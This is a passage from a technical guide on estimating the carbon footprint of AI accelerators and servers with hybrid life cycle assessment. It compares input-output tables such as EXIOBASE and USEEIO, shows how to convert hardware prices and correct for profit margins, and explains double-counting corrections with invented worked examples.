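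The detailed recipes come from tables for 2007, which the consortium adjusted to follow trends in national statistics. More recent versions also scale the results to FIGARO, the European Union's official multi-regional table, which groups computers, chips and optical instruments into a single industry. This scaling can update the size and inputs of that industry as a whole, but not the differences between a chip factory and a computer assembler. Those differences may still partly reflect 2007, before AI accelerators were sold.

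The consortium also assumes that every buyer in a country gets its imports of a product from the same mix of countries. If Taiwan supplied a third of Mexico's imported electronics, the table would show a Mexican server plant and television plant each getting a third of their imported electronics from Taiwan. But the server plant's most valuable chips come overwhelmingly from a few places. An analyst can avoid this problem for a chip bought directly by using the column of the country that made it, but can't avoid it for the chips inside a finished server.

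### Finding chips, servers and data centres

EXIOBASE has no product called "AI accelerator" or even "semiconductors". Stadler and colleagues explain that its groups originally followed the European classification NACE 1.1 and the matching product classification, CPA 2002. The number in brackets after a group's name usually refers to a division of that classification, so the analyst can look up what the group contains.

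Chips are in group 32, "radio, television and communication equipment and apparatus". RAMON-LD's *32.10*, an online copy of the entry for electronic components, lists integrated circuits in the same class as television picture tubes, solar cells, capacitors and printed circuits. Servers are in group 30, office machinery and computers. An accelerator board is harder to place because it is both a set of chips on a printed circuit and a computer part.

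In *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment*, Liu, Jiang and Hertwich matched these groups to the more detailed national tables of four countries. The last column below gives the number of national products they found in each group.

| Hardware or service | EXIOBASE group | Also in the group | Products in US / Chinese / Korean / Japanese tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory chips | 32, radio, television and communication equipment | Televisions, phones, solar cells | 5 / 3 / 6 / 7 |
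| Servers | 30, office machinery and computers | Laptops, printers, photocopiers | 5 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Transformers, switchgear, batteries | 31, electrical machinery | Motors, cables, lamps | 16 / 7 / 17 / 20 |
| Chillers and ventilation | 29, other machinery | Engines, cranes, household appliances | 29 / 10 / 23 / 27 |
| Data centre building | 45, construction | Houses, roads | Outside the comparison |
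| Cloud computing and hosting | 72, computer and related services | Software, consultancy, repairs | Outside the comparison |

Group 72 is a poor match for a data centre. It averages hosting companies, which have few employees and use a lot of electricity, with labour-intensive software companies and consultancies that use little. A company that rents out floor space and power may not be in the group, because a statistical office could class it as real estate. The multiplier also leaves out most of the servers, since standard tables record them as investment, outside A.

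Stadler and colleagues also describe a conversion of the classification to the newer NACE 2 as under way. The two versions use the same numbers for different industries. Division 26 covers computers, communications equipment and their components in NACE 2, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *26 Manufacture of computer, electronic and optical products*, but glass, cement and ceramics in the older version. Division 32, which includes chips in EXIOBASE, covers jewellery, toys and other miscellaneous goods in NACE 2. Matching a purchase ledger coded in NACE 2 to EXIOBASE by number alone could therefore assign the multiplier for cement to a server.

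### Versions, licences and ready-made factors

The newest public version of EXIOBASE, 3.10.1, came out in March 2026. According to the consortium that produces it, the economic tables, energy use and air emissions use data up to 2022. Other accounts vary in age, and those for nutrients stop at 2011. Tables for later years are "now-casts", which extend the series using trade data and International Monetary Fund figures for the wider economy. The consortium advises caution with these. The now-casts are a weak basis for estimating AI hardware emissions, because most of the growth in accelerator sales came after 2022.

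The download contains A, each sector's total output (x) and its total emissions (F), but no multipliers. To calculate them, the analyst:

1. Converts each greenhouse gas in F to CO2e and adds them up, including emissions that do not come from burning fuel. Leaving those out would omit the process gases that escape from chip factories.
2. Divides each sector's emissions by its output to get s.
3. Applies the formula to get M.
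4. Selects the entry for the right product and country of manufacture, such as group 32 in Taiwan.

The EXIOBASE files are too large for a spreadsheet, but Pymrio, a free Python package, can download them and do the calculation. EXIOBASE comes in a product version and an industry version. The product version usually suits hardware better, because the analyst starts from a purchased product. This version assumes that an industry uses the same mix of inputs for everything it makes.

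Academic and other non-commercial users can use version 3.10.1 for free. According to openLCA, a life cycle assessment program that offers EXIOBASE as an add-on, companies need a licence from XIO Sustainability Analytics, which now produces the annual updates. This gives companies a reason to stay with older versions. Climatiq, a company that supplies emission factors, includes version 3.8.2 in every subscription but charges extra for 3.10 and 3.11, according to its *EXIOBASE overview*. Climatiq describes the older version as based on observed data up to 2019. That is true of CO2, but according to Environmental Footprints, a website linked to the project, version 3.8's data end in 2017 for greenhouse gases as a whole and in 2015 for energy.

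Many companies buy a list of multipliers instead of calculating them from the table. Climatiq's multiplier for group 32, *Radio/television and communication equipment and apparatus*, is 0.332 kg CO2e per euro, based on EXIOBASE version 3.8.2 and data for 2019. The invented economy's electronics multiplier happens to be almost the same.

Ready-made factors can also contain substituted values. One version 3.10 factor, Climatiq's *Manufacture of radio / television and communication equipment and apparatus*, covers the industry that includes chipmaking. EXIOBASE's developers marked part of it as an outlier and replaced it with an average for advanced EU economies, or for the world if no EU average exists. This protects users from absurd values, but a buyer who picks a factor for a particular country may get one that partly describes other countries. Calculating M from the files avoids the substitution,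 but the analyst then has to decide whether an odd value is an error.

Switching EXIOBASE versions can change a footprint even if the hardware and spending stay the same. Position Green, which sells sustainability software, warns customers that the move from 3.9 to 3.10 brings the largest changes of any recent release. The reasons include new data, more greenhouse gases, updated global warming potentials and a different treatment of outliers. A company tracking its hardware emissions over several years should recalculate every year with the same version. Position Green already offers factors labelled 3.11, based on data for 2023.

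### The other "hybrid" EXIOBASE

*EXIOBASE HYBRID v3*, the mixed-unit version for 2011, uses the same formula. Its coefficients have units such as tonnes of copper per tonne of machinery or terajoules of electricity per tonne of steel. This helps when the analyst knows weights but not prices. Liu and colleagues note that researchers prefer mixed-unit tables for comparisons with process data because this avoids converting money to physical units, but that such tables usually have less detailed sectors.

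Weight is a sensible unit for the steel, copper and concrete in a data centre, but a bad one for chips. Making NVIDIA's 32 kg B200 board emits about 71 kg CO2e per kilogram, but a mixed-unit table would give it the same emissions as 32 kg of any other equipment in its group. Although price is an imperfect guide to a chip's emissions, it at least distinguishes an accelerator from a photocopier of the same weight.

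EXIOBASE (2024) extended the mixed-unit version into a "consequential" system, which estimates how emissions would change if demand changed. The system models which power plants would supply additional electricity and moves capital goods into the main table. Both features would help in studying a data centre boom, but the mixed-unit data are too old and the product groups too broad for a footprint of current accelerators.

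### Other tables

USEEIO, developed by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the American economy in more than 400 sectors. Cornerstone Sustainability Data Initiative's *Supply Chain GHG Emission Factors v1.4.0* (2025) gives the current factors under an open licence, using American emissions for 2023 and prices in 2024 dollars. USEEIO is the best match for AI hardware by product because it has separate sectors for semiconductors, computers, storage devices and data hosting, although the semiconductor sector also includes solar cells. IBM's *Supply Chain Greenhouse Gas Emission Factors for U.S. Industries and Commodities* counts 1,016 commodities in the published factor set, but many of them share the same factor because the model has only about 400 sectors.

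The version of USEEIO that Liu and colleagues use assumes that foreign factories produce imports in the same way as American ones. It therefore assigns a processor from Taiwan or memory from South Korea the emissions of American chip factories running on American electricity. Choosing USEEIO over EXIOBASE largely means giving up accuracy about the country of production for accuracy about the product.

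FIGARO has the advantage of official status. It covers 46 countries and regions but only 64 industries, and it doesn't list Taiwan separately. Cazcarro, Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues split its 2015 data into 213 products in *FIGARO-E3*, but they used EXIOBASE's monetary structures, so FIGARO-E3 can't serve as an independent check on EXIOBASE's product detail.

The OECD's inter-country tables also use broad industries, with all computers and electronics in one, but they list Taiwan separately. Their strength is consistent trade data for many countries. However, Yamano and Webb report that no country's statistics meet all the ideal requirements, in describing how the OECD extends its coverage.

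GLORIA, a global table from an Australian-led research group, has the widest coverage, with over 160 countries and regions according to Footprint Lab's *Data Documentation*. The International Input-Output Association's *Newsletter* (2026) announced GLORIA's release 060 in February. Liu and colleagues count five sectors for machinery and equipment in GLORIA and eight in EXIOBASE, so GLORIA has less detail on equipment.

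CEDA, from the climate software company Watershed, covers around 400 sectors in 148 countries, combining product detail like USEEIO's with the geographic coverage of a global table. But few countries publish statistics at that level of detail, so CEDA's developers have to estimate much of the data. A country's semiconductor figures, for example, may be estimates rather than the results of a survey of its chipmakers.

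| Table | Sector detail | Countries | Latest data or release | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIOBASE 3.10.1 | 200 products, 163 industries | 44, plus 5 regions | 2022, with estimates for later years | Free for non-commercial use |
| USEEIO | Over 400 sectors | United States | 2023 emissions | Open licence |
| FIGARO | 64 industries | 46, including a rest-of-world region | 2022 in the data EXIOBASE uses | Free |
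| OECD (2023 edition) | 45 industries | 76, plus rest of world | 2020 | Free |
| GLORIA | 120 sectors | Over 160 countries and regions | Release 060, early 2026 | Free for research |
| CEDA | About 400 sectors | 148 | Regular updates | Free version available |

### Which table to use

EXIOBASE is the most suitable starting point for a hybrid assessment of an accelerator. It separates chips from computers and has separate columns for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. It also splits electricity by source, which matters because chip factories use so much electricity. Huo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EMERGING-E*, built a new global table that lists renewable electricity separately, because power generation accounts for a large share of the world's fossil fuel use and CO2 emissions.

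The analyst should work with the full table rather than a purchased list of factors. A factor gives only the sector's total, but to fill the gaps in a process inventory, the analyst needs the sector's individual inputs, listed in A, to see which ones the inventory already covers. The full USEEIO model is also available, and its semiconductor sector is a useful second source for inputs such as design services and insurance. The tables can give quite different results for the same purchase, so it is worth running the calculation with both.

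For a company estimating emissions from its whole equipment budget, USEEIO is the practical choice if it buys mainly in the United States, because of the table's open licence and detailed sectors, provided that the report mentions the assumption about imports. If its purchases are spread over many countries, CEDA or GLORIA would cover more of those countries. GLORIA would also suit a study of chip packaging in South-East Asia, where EXIOBASE has only a regional average.

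FIGARO and the OECD tables are better for national questions, such as how much of Europe's footprint comes from imported electronics. Their industry categories are too broad to estimate the emissions of a single server. The GHG Protocol lists databases for Scope 3 reporting, but it does not endorse them and tells users to read the documentation first. Some databases, for example, count only emissions from burning fuel.

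## Converting hardware prices into emissions

Input-output multipliers give emissions per euro, but a hardware inventory lists kilograms, dies and boards, so the analyst needs prices to connect the two. Hagenaars and colleagues list uncertain price data as one of the four main limitations of hybrid assessment. The problem is unusually severe for AI accelerators because they sell for several times what they cost to make.

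### From an invoice to the table's euros

An invoice shows the purchaser's price, which includes taxes, freight and the margins of wholesalers and retailers. EXIOBASE uses basic prices, meaning what the producer receives. Applying an EXIOBASE multiplier to the invoice total therefore overestimates emissions, a mistake that Climatiq describes as common. A company that buys directly from a manufacturer probably pays close to the basic price.

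An analyst who doesn't know how much to deduct can use averages from some databases. Eora, another global input-output table, publishes separate layers for trade margins, transport margins, taxes and subsidies. Climatiq notes that EXIOBASE 3.11 includes country-specific coefficients for converting the database's factors to purchaser's prices. These averages are unlikely to match a cloud company's bulk contract. The analyst should assign the freight and the reseller's margin to the transport and trade sectors instead of dropping them, because those services cause emissions too.

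Each year's EXIOBASE table is in euros at that year's prices, so the price of a recent purchase needs converting to euros and adjusting for inflation since that year. Liu and colleagues use the European Central Bank's average exchange rate for the table's year. The order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a server costs $110,000, dollar and euro prices have both risen 10 per cent since the table's year, and the euro has risen from $1.00 to $1.10. Removing inflation first and converting at the old rate gives €100,000, while converting at today's rate and then removing inflation gives about €91,000. The old rate is better if the manufacturer sets its prices in dollars, because the fall in the dollar did not change what it makes or emits.

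Climatiq recommends sector-specific inflation rates because prices change differently across industries. Even a sector index can distort emissions estimates for computing hardware, because statistical offices often adjust computer prices for quality. A chip that is twice as fast at the same price can therefore count as a price cut. Adjusting for this raises the spending figure and the estimated emissions, whether or not making the faster chip caused more emissions. Ready-made adjustments can also contain errors. Position Green offers EXIOBASE factors adjusted for inflation to 2024 and 2025, and Climatiq had to update its 2025 values after the source found a problem with the adjusted factors.

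The figures in this example are invented. A company pays €119,000 for a server, of which €19,000 is tax, €8,000 goes to the reseller and €2,000 pays for freight. The manufacturer receives the remaining €90,000. If server prices have risen 12.5 per cent since the input-output table's base year, this equals €80,000 in that year's prices. At 0.3 kg CO2e per euro, making the server emitted 24 tonnes of CO2e. Applying the same factor to the full €119,000 would give 35.7 tonnes, almost 50 per cent more.

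The analyst also has to choose the producing country. Liu and colleagues calculated EXIOBASE multipliers for seven groups of machinery and equipment, with and without imported inputs. Most lie between 0.09 and 0.48 kg CO2e per euro for the United States, 0.18 and 0.48 for Japan, 0.10 and 0.75 for South Korea, and 0.86 and 1.6 for China. They suggest that China's values reflect both its coal power and its low equipment prices, because a cheaper machine has higher emissions per euro even if it is made the same way.

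The seller's location is a poor guide to where a product was made. NVIDIA is an American company, but TSMC makes its processors in Taiwan, and much of the world's high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. For buyers who don't know the country of production, SWC (2026), a British consultancy, provides factors that average the countries supplying the buyer's market. This average works for ordinary office equipment, but for an accelerator it would give weight to countries that supply other electronics and no advanced chips.

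### What a high profit margin does to the estimate

Using a sector multiplier means assuming that a producer spends a typical share of its revenue on inputs such as electricity and process gases. If a typical producer spends 60 cents of every euro on materials and components, a seller that keeps 80 cents as profit must spend less on them, so a euro of its sales causes fewer emissions than the sector average.

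Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the costs for a current accelerator:

| Cost item | Estimate per B200 |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 |
| Two processor dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 |
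| Total | about $6,400 |

These are estimates, because NVIDIA and its suppliers do not publish the figures. Epoch AI assumes that a processed wafer costs $17,000 and that 40 to 70 per cent of the dies on it work. It prices memory at $14 to $17 per gigabyte and derives the packaging cost from TSMC's revenue. It then runs a simulation that draws repeatedly from the plausible range for each input. The loss from failed packages is especially uncertain, at $420 to $1,700. It is also one of the few costs that should track emissions closely, since every failed package wastes finished dies and memory.

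Reported selling prices are $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a margin of about 80 per cent. These prices are approximate. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave this range and later said that prices would vary because the company would not sell the chip on its own.

The table below multiplies both the sale price and the production cost by an illustrative 0.3 kg CO2e per euro, with an assumed exchange rate of $1.10 per euro and no adjustment for inflation. The physical estimate is one-eighth of the footprint NVIDIA published for its board of eight B200s.

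| Basis | Amount | Emissions (kg CO2e) | Multiple of physical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price, high | $40,000 | 10,900 | 38 |
| Sale price, low | $30,000 | 8,200 | 29 |
| Production cost | $6,400 | 1,750 | 6 |
| Physical estimate | – | 284 | 1 |

Using production cost removes most of the gap but still gives a result six times the physical estimate. Truncation error is unlikely to explain the rest. Even if NVIDIA's footprint missed half of the true emissions, the top of the range that Hagenaars and colleagues cite, the total would be 568 kg, a third of the cost-based result.

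Supplier profits probably explain part of the remaining gap, because Epoch AI's production cost consists largely of the prices TSMC and the memory makers charge, which include their own margins. The multiplier is another likely cause. It would have to be about 0.05 kg per euro to reproduce NVIDIA's footprint from the production cost. That is below the range Liu and colleagues report for any of the four countries, and their figures would be slightly higher if they included fluorinated gases. A multiplier of 0.3 may be reasonable for an average electronic product but several times too high for this one.

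Cost is a better guide to how emissions divide between parts than to their total. Memory accounts for about 45 per cent of Epoch AI's cost estimate and 49 per cent of NVIDIA's footprint. An analyst could therefore use costs to decide which parts to study first, even when the emissions total calculated from them is far too high.

Conversion is also harder for complete servers, because the invoice may not list a separate price for the accelerators. Epoch AI notes that most revenue from this generation of chips comes from servers and racks, whose other components probably carry lower margins. Applying NVIDIA's overall margin of about 73 per cent to a $35,000 chip would give a production cost of $9,450 and emissions of about 2,600 kg, half as much again as the chip-level estimate. Applying the chip's 80 per cent margin to a whole server would remove too much of the price and underestimate the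 emissions.

### Memory prices

A price can also change while production stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory. At NVIDIA's footprint of 0.78 kg per gigabyte, making that memory emits about 150 kg. The table shows how a spend-based estimate changes if the memory price halves or doubles from $15 per gigabyte. These price changes are hypothetical, and the multiplier and exchange rate are the same as before.

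| Memory price per gigabyte | Cost of memory | Spend-based estimate (kg CO2e) | Physical estimate (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | $1,440 | 393 | 150 |
| $15 | $2,880 | 785 | 150 |
| $30 | $5,760 | 1,571 | 150 |

A company that bought the same number of accelerators before and after a shortage raised prices could report twice the emissions from memory the second time, although the factory made the same stacks in the same way. When prices fell again, the company would appear to have cut its emissions. At a price below about $2.90 per gigabyte, the spend-based estimate would be lower than the physical one, so the error can go in either direction.

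Even without a shortage, Epoch AI's price range of $14 to $17 puts the highest spend-based estimate 21 per cent above the lowest. Memory makers negotiate prices with each customer, and these can vary considerably with the size and length of the contract. Two companies could therefore report different emissions for identical memory because one negotiated a lower price.

An accurate price index for high-bandwidth memory would correct for market-wide swings, though not for differences between contracts. A general inflation index would correct for neither. Waiting for a newer input-output table helps only partly. If prices rise across the whole sector, the new multiplier will reflect the sector's lower emissions per euro. But EXIOBASE groups chips with televisions and phones, so a jump in memory prices alone would barely change the multiplier.

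### Three estimates for data-centre equipment

Smith, Mann and Lal (2026), in *Carbon Accounting and Beyond*, compared their own life cycle models of data-centre IT equipment with two methods that companies commonly use to estimate its footprint, spend-based estimates and the average-data method. The average-data method multiplies physical quantities, such as the number or weight of machines, by average emission factors. Some of the life cycle models grouped equipment broadly for company-wide reporting, while others were more detailed, for operating decisions. They tested the models with sensitivity and uncertainty analyses before making the comparison.

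The life cycle models gave 0.710 kg CO2e per kWh, and the average-data method gave 0.723, less than 2 per cent more. The spend-based method gave 1.07, 48 per cent above the average-data result. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to volatile market prices, which can change spending on equipment without any change in quantity and which affect only the spend-based method.

Prices could plausibly explain the higher spend-based estimate, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. The estimate should also be higher if it includes suppliers that the physical methods leave out, and it could be higher because the sector average does not fit servers. Close agreement between the physical methods does not show that prices are the cause, since both methods could miss the same services and distant suppliers. A more direct test would keep the equipment fixed and recalculate the spend-based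 figure with prices from several years.

The 48 per cent figure may also understate the disagreement about manufacturing. A cleaner grid was the most effective of the reductions that Smith and colleagues modelled, which suggests that electricity for running the machines makes up much of the total. If all three methods treat that electricity in the same way, the whole difference of about 0.35 kg comes from the equipment, and it would be more than 48 per cent of the equipment's own emissions.

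### Reducing price errors

Replacing the sale price with the production cost is the simplest correction for an accelerator, and it cuts the B200 estimate by about four-fifths. However, it requires a cost study like Epoch AI's for every product, and the result goes out of date as yields and memory prices change. Epoch AI's figure also excludes research and development, which NVIDIA pays for out of its margin and which causes emissions. If a tenth of a $35,000 sale price pays for research and design, and such services emit 0.1 kg per euro, they would add about 320 kg, more than NVIDIA's entire physical estimate. It is therefore better to apply manufacturing multipliers to the production cost, a services multiplier to research and design, and no multiplier to the remaining profit.

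Analysts can avoid the price problem by using physical quantities for every part they can count. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says its method has moved from spend-based calculation to life cycle assessment. This approach requires analysts to collect die areas, memory capacities and factory data, much of which suppliers keep secret. Services such as insurance have no useful physical unit, so a hybrid assessment still needs prices for them.

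*Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation* (Agez, Muller and colleagues, 2022) points out that the input-output part of a hybrid result is proportional to the price. Suppose the correct addition to the B200's physical estimate of 284 kg were 60 kg. A price that is 20 per cent too high would add another 12 kg, raising the total by only 3.5 per cent. But using a $35,000 sale price where the calculation needs the $6,400 production cost would raise the addition to about 330 kg, which is more than the physical estimate it was meant to complete.

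Region-specific prices help when the same product sells for different amounts in different countries. A Chinese multiplier reflects Chinese prices, so applying it to a higher European price overestimates emissions. Good prices are hard to find, however. Liu and colleagues found that about 54 per cent of the machinery and equipment prices in ecoinvent, the process database they used, were estimated from the cost of inputs, leaving out labour, profit and overheads. Only about 13 per cent came from United Nations trade statistics. When Liu and colleagues tested other prices, comparisons between products still held, but the absolute levels changed.

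Dividing a known physical footprint by a price that is too low overstates emissions per euro, and Liu and colleagues suspect this happened with ecoinvent. But multiplying that price by a sector's purchases to estimate missing inputs makes the estimate too low.

### Using another input as the link

Agez and colleagues propose a way to avoid the product's price altogether. Input-output analysis assumes that a sector buys its inputs in fixed proportions. If the process inventory and the input-output table both record one input well, the analyst can use it to estimate the others:

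missing input = (sector's spending on the missing input ÷ sector's spending on the shared input) × quantity of the shared input in the inventory × price of the shared input

Agez and colleagues use a building as their example. Construction prices vary widely between projects, but the price of cement is fairly stable. In an illustration with invented numbers, the construction sector spends 5 cents of each euro on cement and 10 cents on services. A building's inventory lists 100 tonnes of cement at €100 per tonne, or €10,000. Because the sector spends twice as much on services as on cement, the estimate for services is €20,000, and the analyst doesn't need the price of the building. For a landfill, they use direct CO2 emissions as the link, which requires no price. The method let them add input-output data to 982 more ecoinvent processes, mainly for waste treatment and buildings.

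Both data sources must count the shared input fully, because an omission from the process inventory would shrink the estimates for everything else, while an omission from the input-output table would inflate them. The input should also be important to the sector and appear in similar proportions across its activities. Agez and colleagues choose links by judgement because statistics on how much these proportions vary are almost never available.

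For chips, the natural candidate for the link is the factory's electricity. Suppose an inventory shows that making an accelerator's chips took 300 kWh at €0.10 per kWh, or €30. If the electronics sector spends 2 cents of each euro on electricity and 10 cents on business services, the estimate for services is €150. Starting from a sale price of $35,000 instead would give about €3,200. All of these inputs except the sale price are invented, but the example shows that the choice of link can greatly change the result.

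Electricity meets the second condition poorly in EXIOBASE, because the group that contains chips also contains television and phone assembly. If chip factories actually spend 4 cents of each euro on electricity and the same 10 cents on services, the correct figure is €75, half the estimate. USEEIO's separate semiconductor sector should fit better, but using it assumes American production. Direct emissions are a weak alternative to electricity, because factories differ in how much process gas they destroy before it escapes. A factory's electricity use also cannot predict what NVIDIA spends on chip design, because NVIDIA does not own the factory. Electricity is therefore suitable for estimating the services that the factory's owner buys, but the figure for design spending should come from the designer's accounts.

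## Joining process and input-output data without counting twice

The last step is to join the process inventory, multipliers and prices. The main risk is counting an input in both the inventory and the sector data, because a sector's recorded purchases cover everything its firms buy, including the electricity, metal and chemicals already in the inventory.

### Known and unknown gaps

The right way to fill a gap depends on what the analyst knows about it. In a battery example from Hagenaars and colleagues, the analyst may know that a kilogram of battery needs 0.1 kg of polypropylene but have no data on polypropylene production. The analyst can then use emissions data for the basic plastics sector. For solvents, the analyst may know neither the amount nor the production process, and may not think of research and development at all. Filling these last two gaps requires the stronger assumption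 that the battery maker buys solvents and research in the same proportions as the rest of its sector.

The process data for an AI server have all of these gaps. The analyst may have a cooling fan's price from the bill of materials but no process data on making the fan. They may know that chip factories use photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, but not how much. Licences for chip-design software are easy to forget.

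Agez, Majeau-Bettez and colleagues (2020) explain in *Lifting the veil on the correction of double counting incidents* that the risk of double counting comes from the bolder assumption, which uses the sector's purchases to guess what else the inventory is missing. This brings in everything the sector buys, so the analyst then has to remove whatever the inventory already covers. Applying a multiplier to the fan creates no overlap, because the inventory has nothing for the fan's production.

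Double counting is harder to avoid because inventories rarely distinguish an input that a process does not need from one that nobody measured. If an inventory for an accelerator has no entry for helium, the factory may use none or the analyst may have found no figure. Agez and colleagues ask database providers to record true zeros so that later users know which blanks to fill.

### A worked example

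Suppose a process inventory for an AI server gives 3,000 kg CO2e. Input-output data suggest that making the server takes €3,000 of chemicals, which add 2,400 kg at 0.8 kg per euro, and maintenance, which adds 600 kg. The total is 6,000 kg. However, the inventory already included €1,000 of those chemicals. They account for 800 kg of the input-output addition, so the analyst subtracts that amount and gets 5,200 kg.

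The analyst should remove the input-output figure for the duplicated chemicals and keep the inventory figure, because it describes the actual chemicals rather than a sector average. If the inventory figure is 500 kg of emissions, those 500 kg stay in the total.

Agez and colleagues call this subtraction the by-product correction. An analyst who uses it trusts the sector's total of €3,000 and treats the inventory's €1,000 as incomplete. An analyst who uses the binary correction instead trusts the inventory. If it contains any chemicals, the analyst assumes that it contains all of them and deletes the whole 2,400 kg, which leaves 3,600 kg.

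| Treatment of the chemicals | Total (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 6,000 |
| By-product correction | 5,200 |
| Binary correction | 3,600 |

The two corrected totals differ by 1,600 kg, more than half of the original inventory. The better estimate is 3,600 kg if this server needs only €1,000 of chemicals, and 5,200 kg if the inventory missed two-thirds of them. The factory's actual spending on chemicals would show which is the case, but chipmakers do not publish it by product.

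### How corrections go wrong

Agez and colleagues compare corrections for double counting on a hypothetical pump that sells for €12. The machinery sector spends 3 cents of each euro on steel, so the input-output data add €0.36 of steel. The inventory already lists 1 kg of stainless steel, worth €0.75. The binary correction deletes the €0.36, but part of the pump's steel arrived as prefabricated parts, which the input-output table records under fabricated metal. The correction leaves that purchase in, so the calculation still counts some of the steel twice.

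The same thing can happen to an accelerator board, which fits EXIOBASE's group for chips about as well as its group for computers. If the analyst matches the board to the chip group, the binary correction removes only the server maker's purchases from that group. Any boards that the table records as computer parts are then counted twice, once in the table and once in the inventory.

The by-product correction handles the prefabricated parts properly because it subtracts the full value of the steel, but it leaves a negative purchase of €0.36 − €0.75 = −€0.39. This is arithmetically correct but awkward to interpret. Chips are prone to this problem because the chemicals used to make them must be exceptionally pure and are therefore expensive. If the chemicals in the server's inventory had cost €4,000, the analyst would subtract 3,200 kg and get 2,800 kg, which is less than the inventory alone.

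A variant, the tier-wise correction, avoids negative purchases by subtracting the surplus from steel used elsewhere in the supply chain, but it can subtract the wrong steel, such as that in the building where the pump was made.

The binary correction can also add inputs that the product does not use. The invented pump contains no plastic, but the calculation adds the machinery sector's average amount because the inventory does not mark plastic as zero. An analyst who knows the product can enter such zeros by hand. This is feasible for one server but not for a database with 14,000 processes. Agez and colleagues calculate that it would mean filling in a table of 200 by 14,000 cells.

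### Checking the result against the price

A producer's purchases plus its wages, taxes and profit must add up to the price of its product. The analyst can use this to check for missing inputs and to limit how much to add.

Weinold and Majeau-Bettez (2025), in *A Unifying Theory of Hybrid Life-Cycle Assessment*, describe a scaling method that uses this limit. Suppose an accelerator sells for €30,000, of which €24,000 goes to wages, taxes and profit, leaving €6,000 for purchases. If the inventory accounts for €5,000 of these, at most €1,000 is missing. The sector's average spending, applied to the full price, might suggest €3,000 of missing services. The analyst then scales each inferred purchase down to a third, so that together they total €1,000.

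This is especially useful for AI hardware because it prevents a high profit margin from being counted as purchases that were never made. However, it requires the margin on the specific product, not the company's average.

### Five methods

Hagenaars and colleagues sort hybrid studies by the structure of their calculations.

| Method | Their name for it | How it joins the data | Share of 114 studies |
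|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tiered addition | Classic tiered | Adds an input-output estimate to a process total | 35% |
| Systematic tiered assessment | Systematic tiered | Links the two tables in one direction | 18% |
| Full integration | Integrated | Links the two tables in both directions | 10% |
| Splitting a sector | Matrix augmentation | Adds a new sector to the input-output table | 22% |
| Path exchange | Path exchange | Replaces parts of an input-output estimate with process data | 9% |

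Most of the remaining studies combine methods, in one of two ways described by Hagenaars and colleagues. Data hybridisation, which includes simple addition, sector splitting and path exchange, keeps the structure of one calculation and feeds it data from the other. Computational hybridisation, which includes systematic tiered assessment and full integration, leaves both data sets unchanged and joins them in one larger matrix. The larger matrix makes a study easier to check because a reader can see which entries connect the two tables.

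### Simple tiered addition

The analyst calculates emissions for chosen parts of the product from process data, multiplies spending on everything else by a sector multiplier, and adds the two results. About 18 per cent of the studies in the review apply process data to use, disposal and the largest contributors, and input-output data to the remaining upstream stages. Another 9 per cent use process data for Scopes 1 and 2, and input-output data for Scope 3.

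For an AI server, the analyst could take NVIDIA's published footprint for the accelerator board and a process estimate for the host, then add spend-based estimates for chip design, insurance and maintenance. This is quick, but it risks double counting because a published footprint is a total with a short breakdown and does not list every purchase behind it. An analyst who adds speciality chemicals by spending can't tell how many of them NVIDIA's figure already includes. Services are safer to add because physical inventories seldom include them.

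Hagenaars and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the simple tiered studies did not address double counting. The totals in these studies are not necessarily wrong. The reviewers searched each paper for the term and read the passages they found, so the 79 per cent would include any study whose analyst avoided overlaps without mentioning them. A study that added only items known to be missing from the process data had nothing to correct. But for most of the 79 per cent, readers cannot tell whether anything was counted twice, and the reviewers conclude that simple addition is unsuitable for promoting products or recommending policies.

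Several signs suggest that a hybrid total contains duplicates:

- The analyst applied a multiplier to the whole price of a product and then added a process footprint for the same product.
- The study has no list that assigns each purchase to either process data or input-output data.
- One material appears under two names, such as steel in the inventory and fabricated metal in the spending data.
- The purchases in the inventory, the purchases from the sector data and the producer's wages and profit come to more than the price.
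- The process database already includes factories and machines, and the analyst added capital goods from an input-output table as well.
- The study names no correction method, although it used a sector's average purchases to fill gaps.

The price test is the most reliable of these, but few studies publish enough data to apply it.

### Systematic tiered assessment

This method does the same job with one formula. In the notation of Hagenaars and colleagues, slightly simplified:

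```
q = [ Bp   Bio ] × [  Ap       0     ]⁻¹ × [ fp ]
                   [ −Cu   I − Aio   ]     [ 0  ]
```

- q is the total emissions of the product.
- Bp is the direct emissions of each process in the inventory.
- Bio is the direct emissions of each sector per euro of output, the row called s in the multiplier formula.
- Ap is the process table. Each column is one process, with its output as a positive number and its inputs as negative numbers, in physical units.
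- Aio is the input-output coefficient table, called A in the multiplier formula.
- I is the identity matrix.
- Cu is the upstream cut-off matrix. Each column lists what one process buys from each sector, in euros, beyond what the inventory covers.
- fp is the product under study, such as one server.
- The 0 in the last column means that nobody orders anything from the sectors directly. The 0 in the large matrix means that the sectors buy nothing from the processes.

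Multiplying this out gives two terms:

q = Bp Ap⁻¹ fp + M Cu Ap⁻¹ fp

M is the row of multipliers, Bio(I − Aio)⁻¹, and Ap⁻¹ fp is how many times each process has to run. The left-hand term is therefore the ordinary process result, and the right-hand term is the emissions behind the missing purchases.

In an invented example, one process makes accelerators and another makes servers, and each server contains eight accelerators.

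| | Make an accelerator | Make a server |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1 | −8 |
| Servers | 0 | 1 |
| Emissions in the inventory (kg CO2e) | 150 | 800 |
| Services missing from the inventory (€) | 100 | 300 |

The top two rows are Ap, the third is Bp and the last is Cu, which has a single row because there is only one sector. To deliver one server, the accelerator process runs eight times and the server process once. The inventory gives 8 × 150 + 800 = 2,000 kg. The missing services come to 8 × €100 + €300 = €1,100. At 0.1 kg per euro, they add 110 kg, for a total of 2,110 kg. The formula automatically multiplies the accelerator's missing services by eight, which is easy to forget when adding items by hand.

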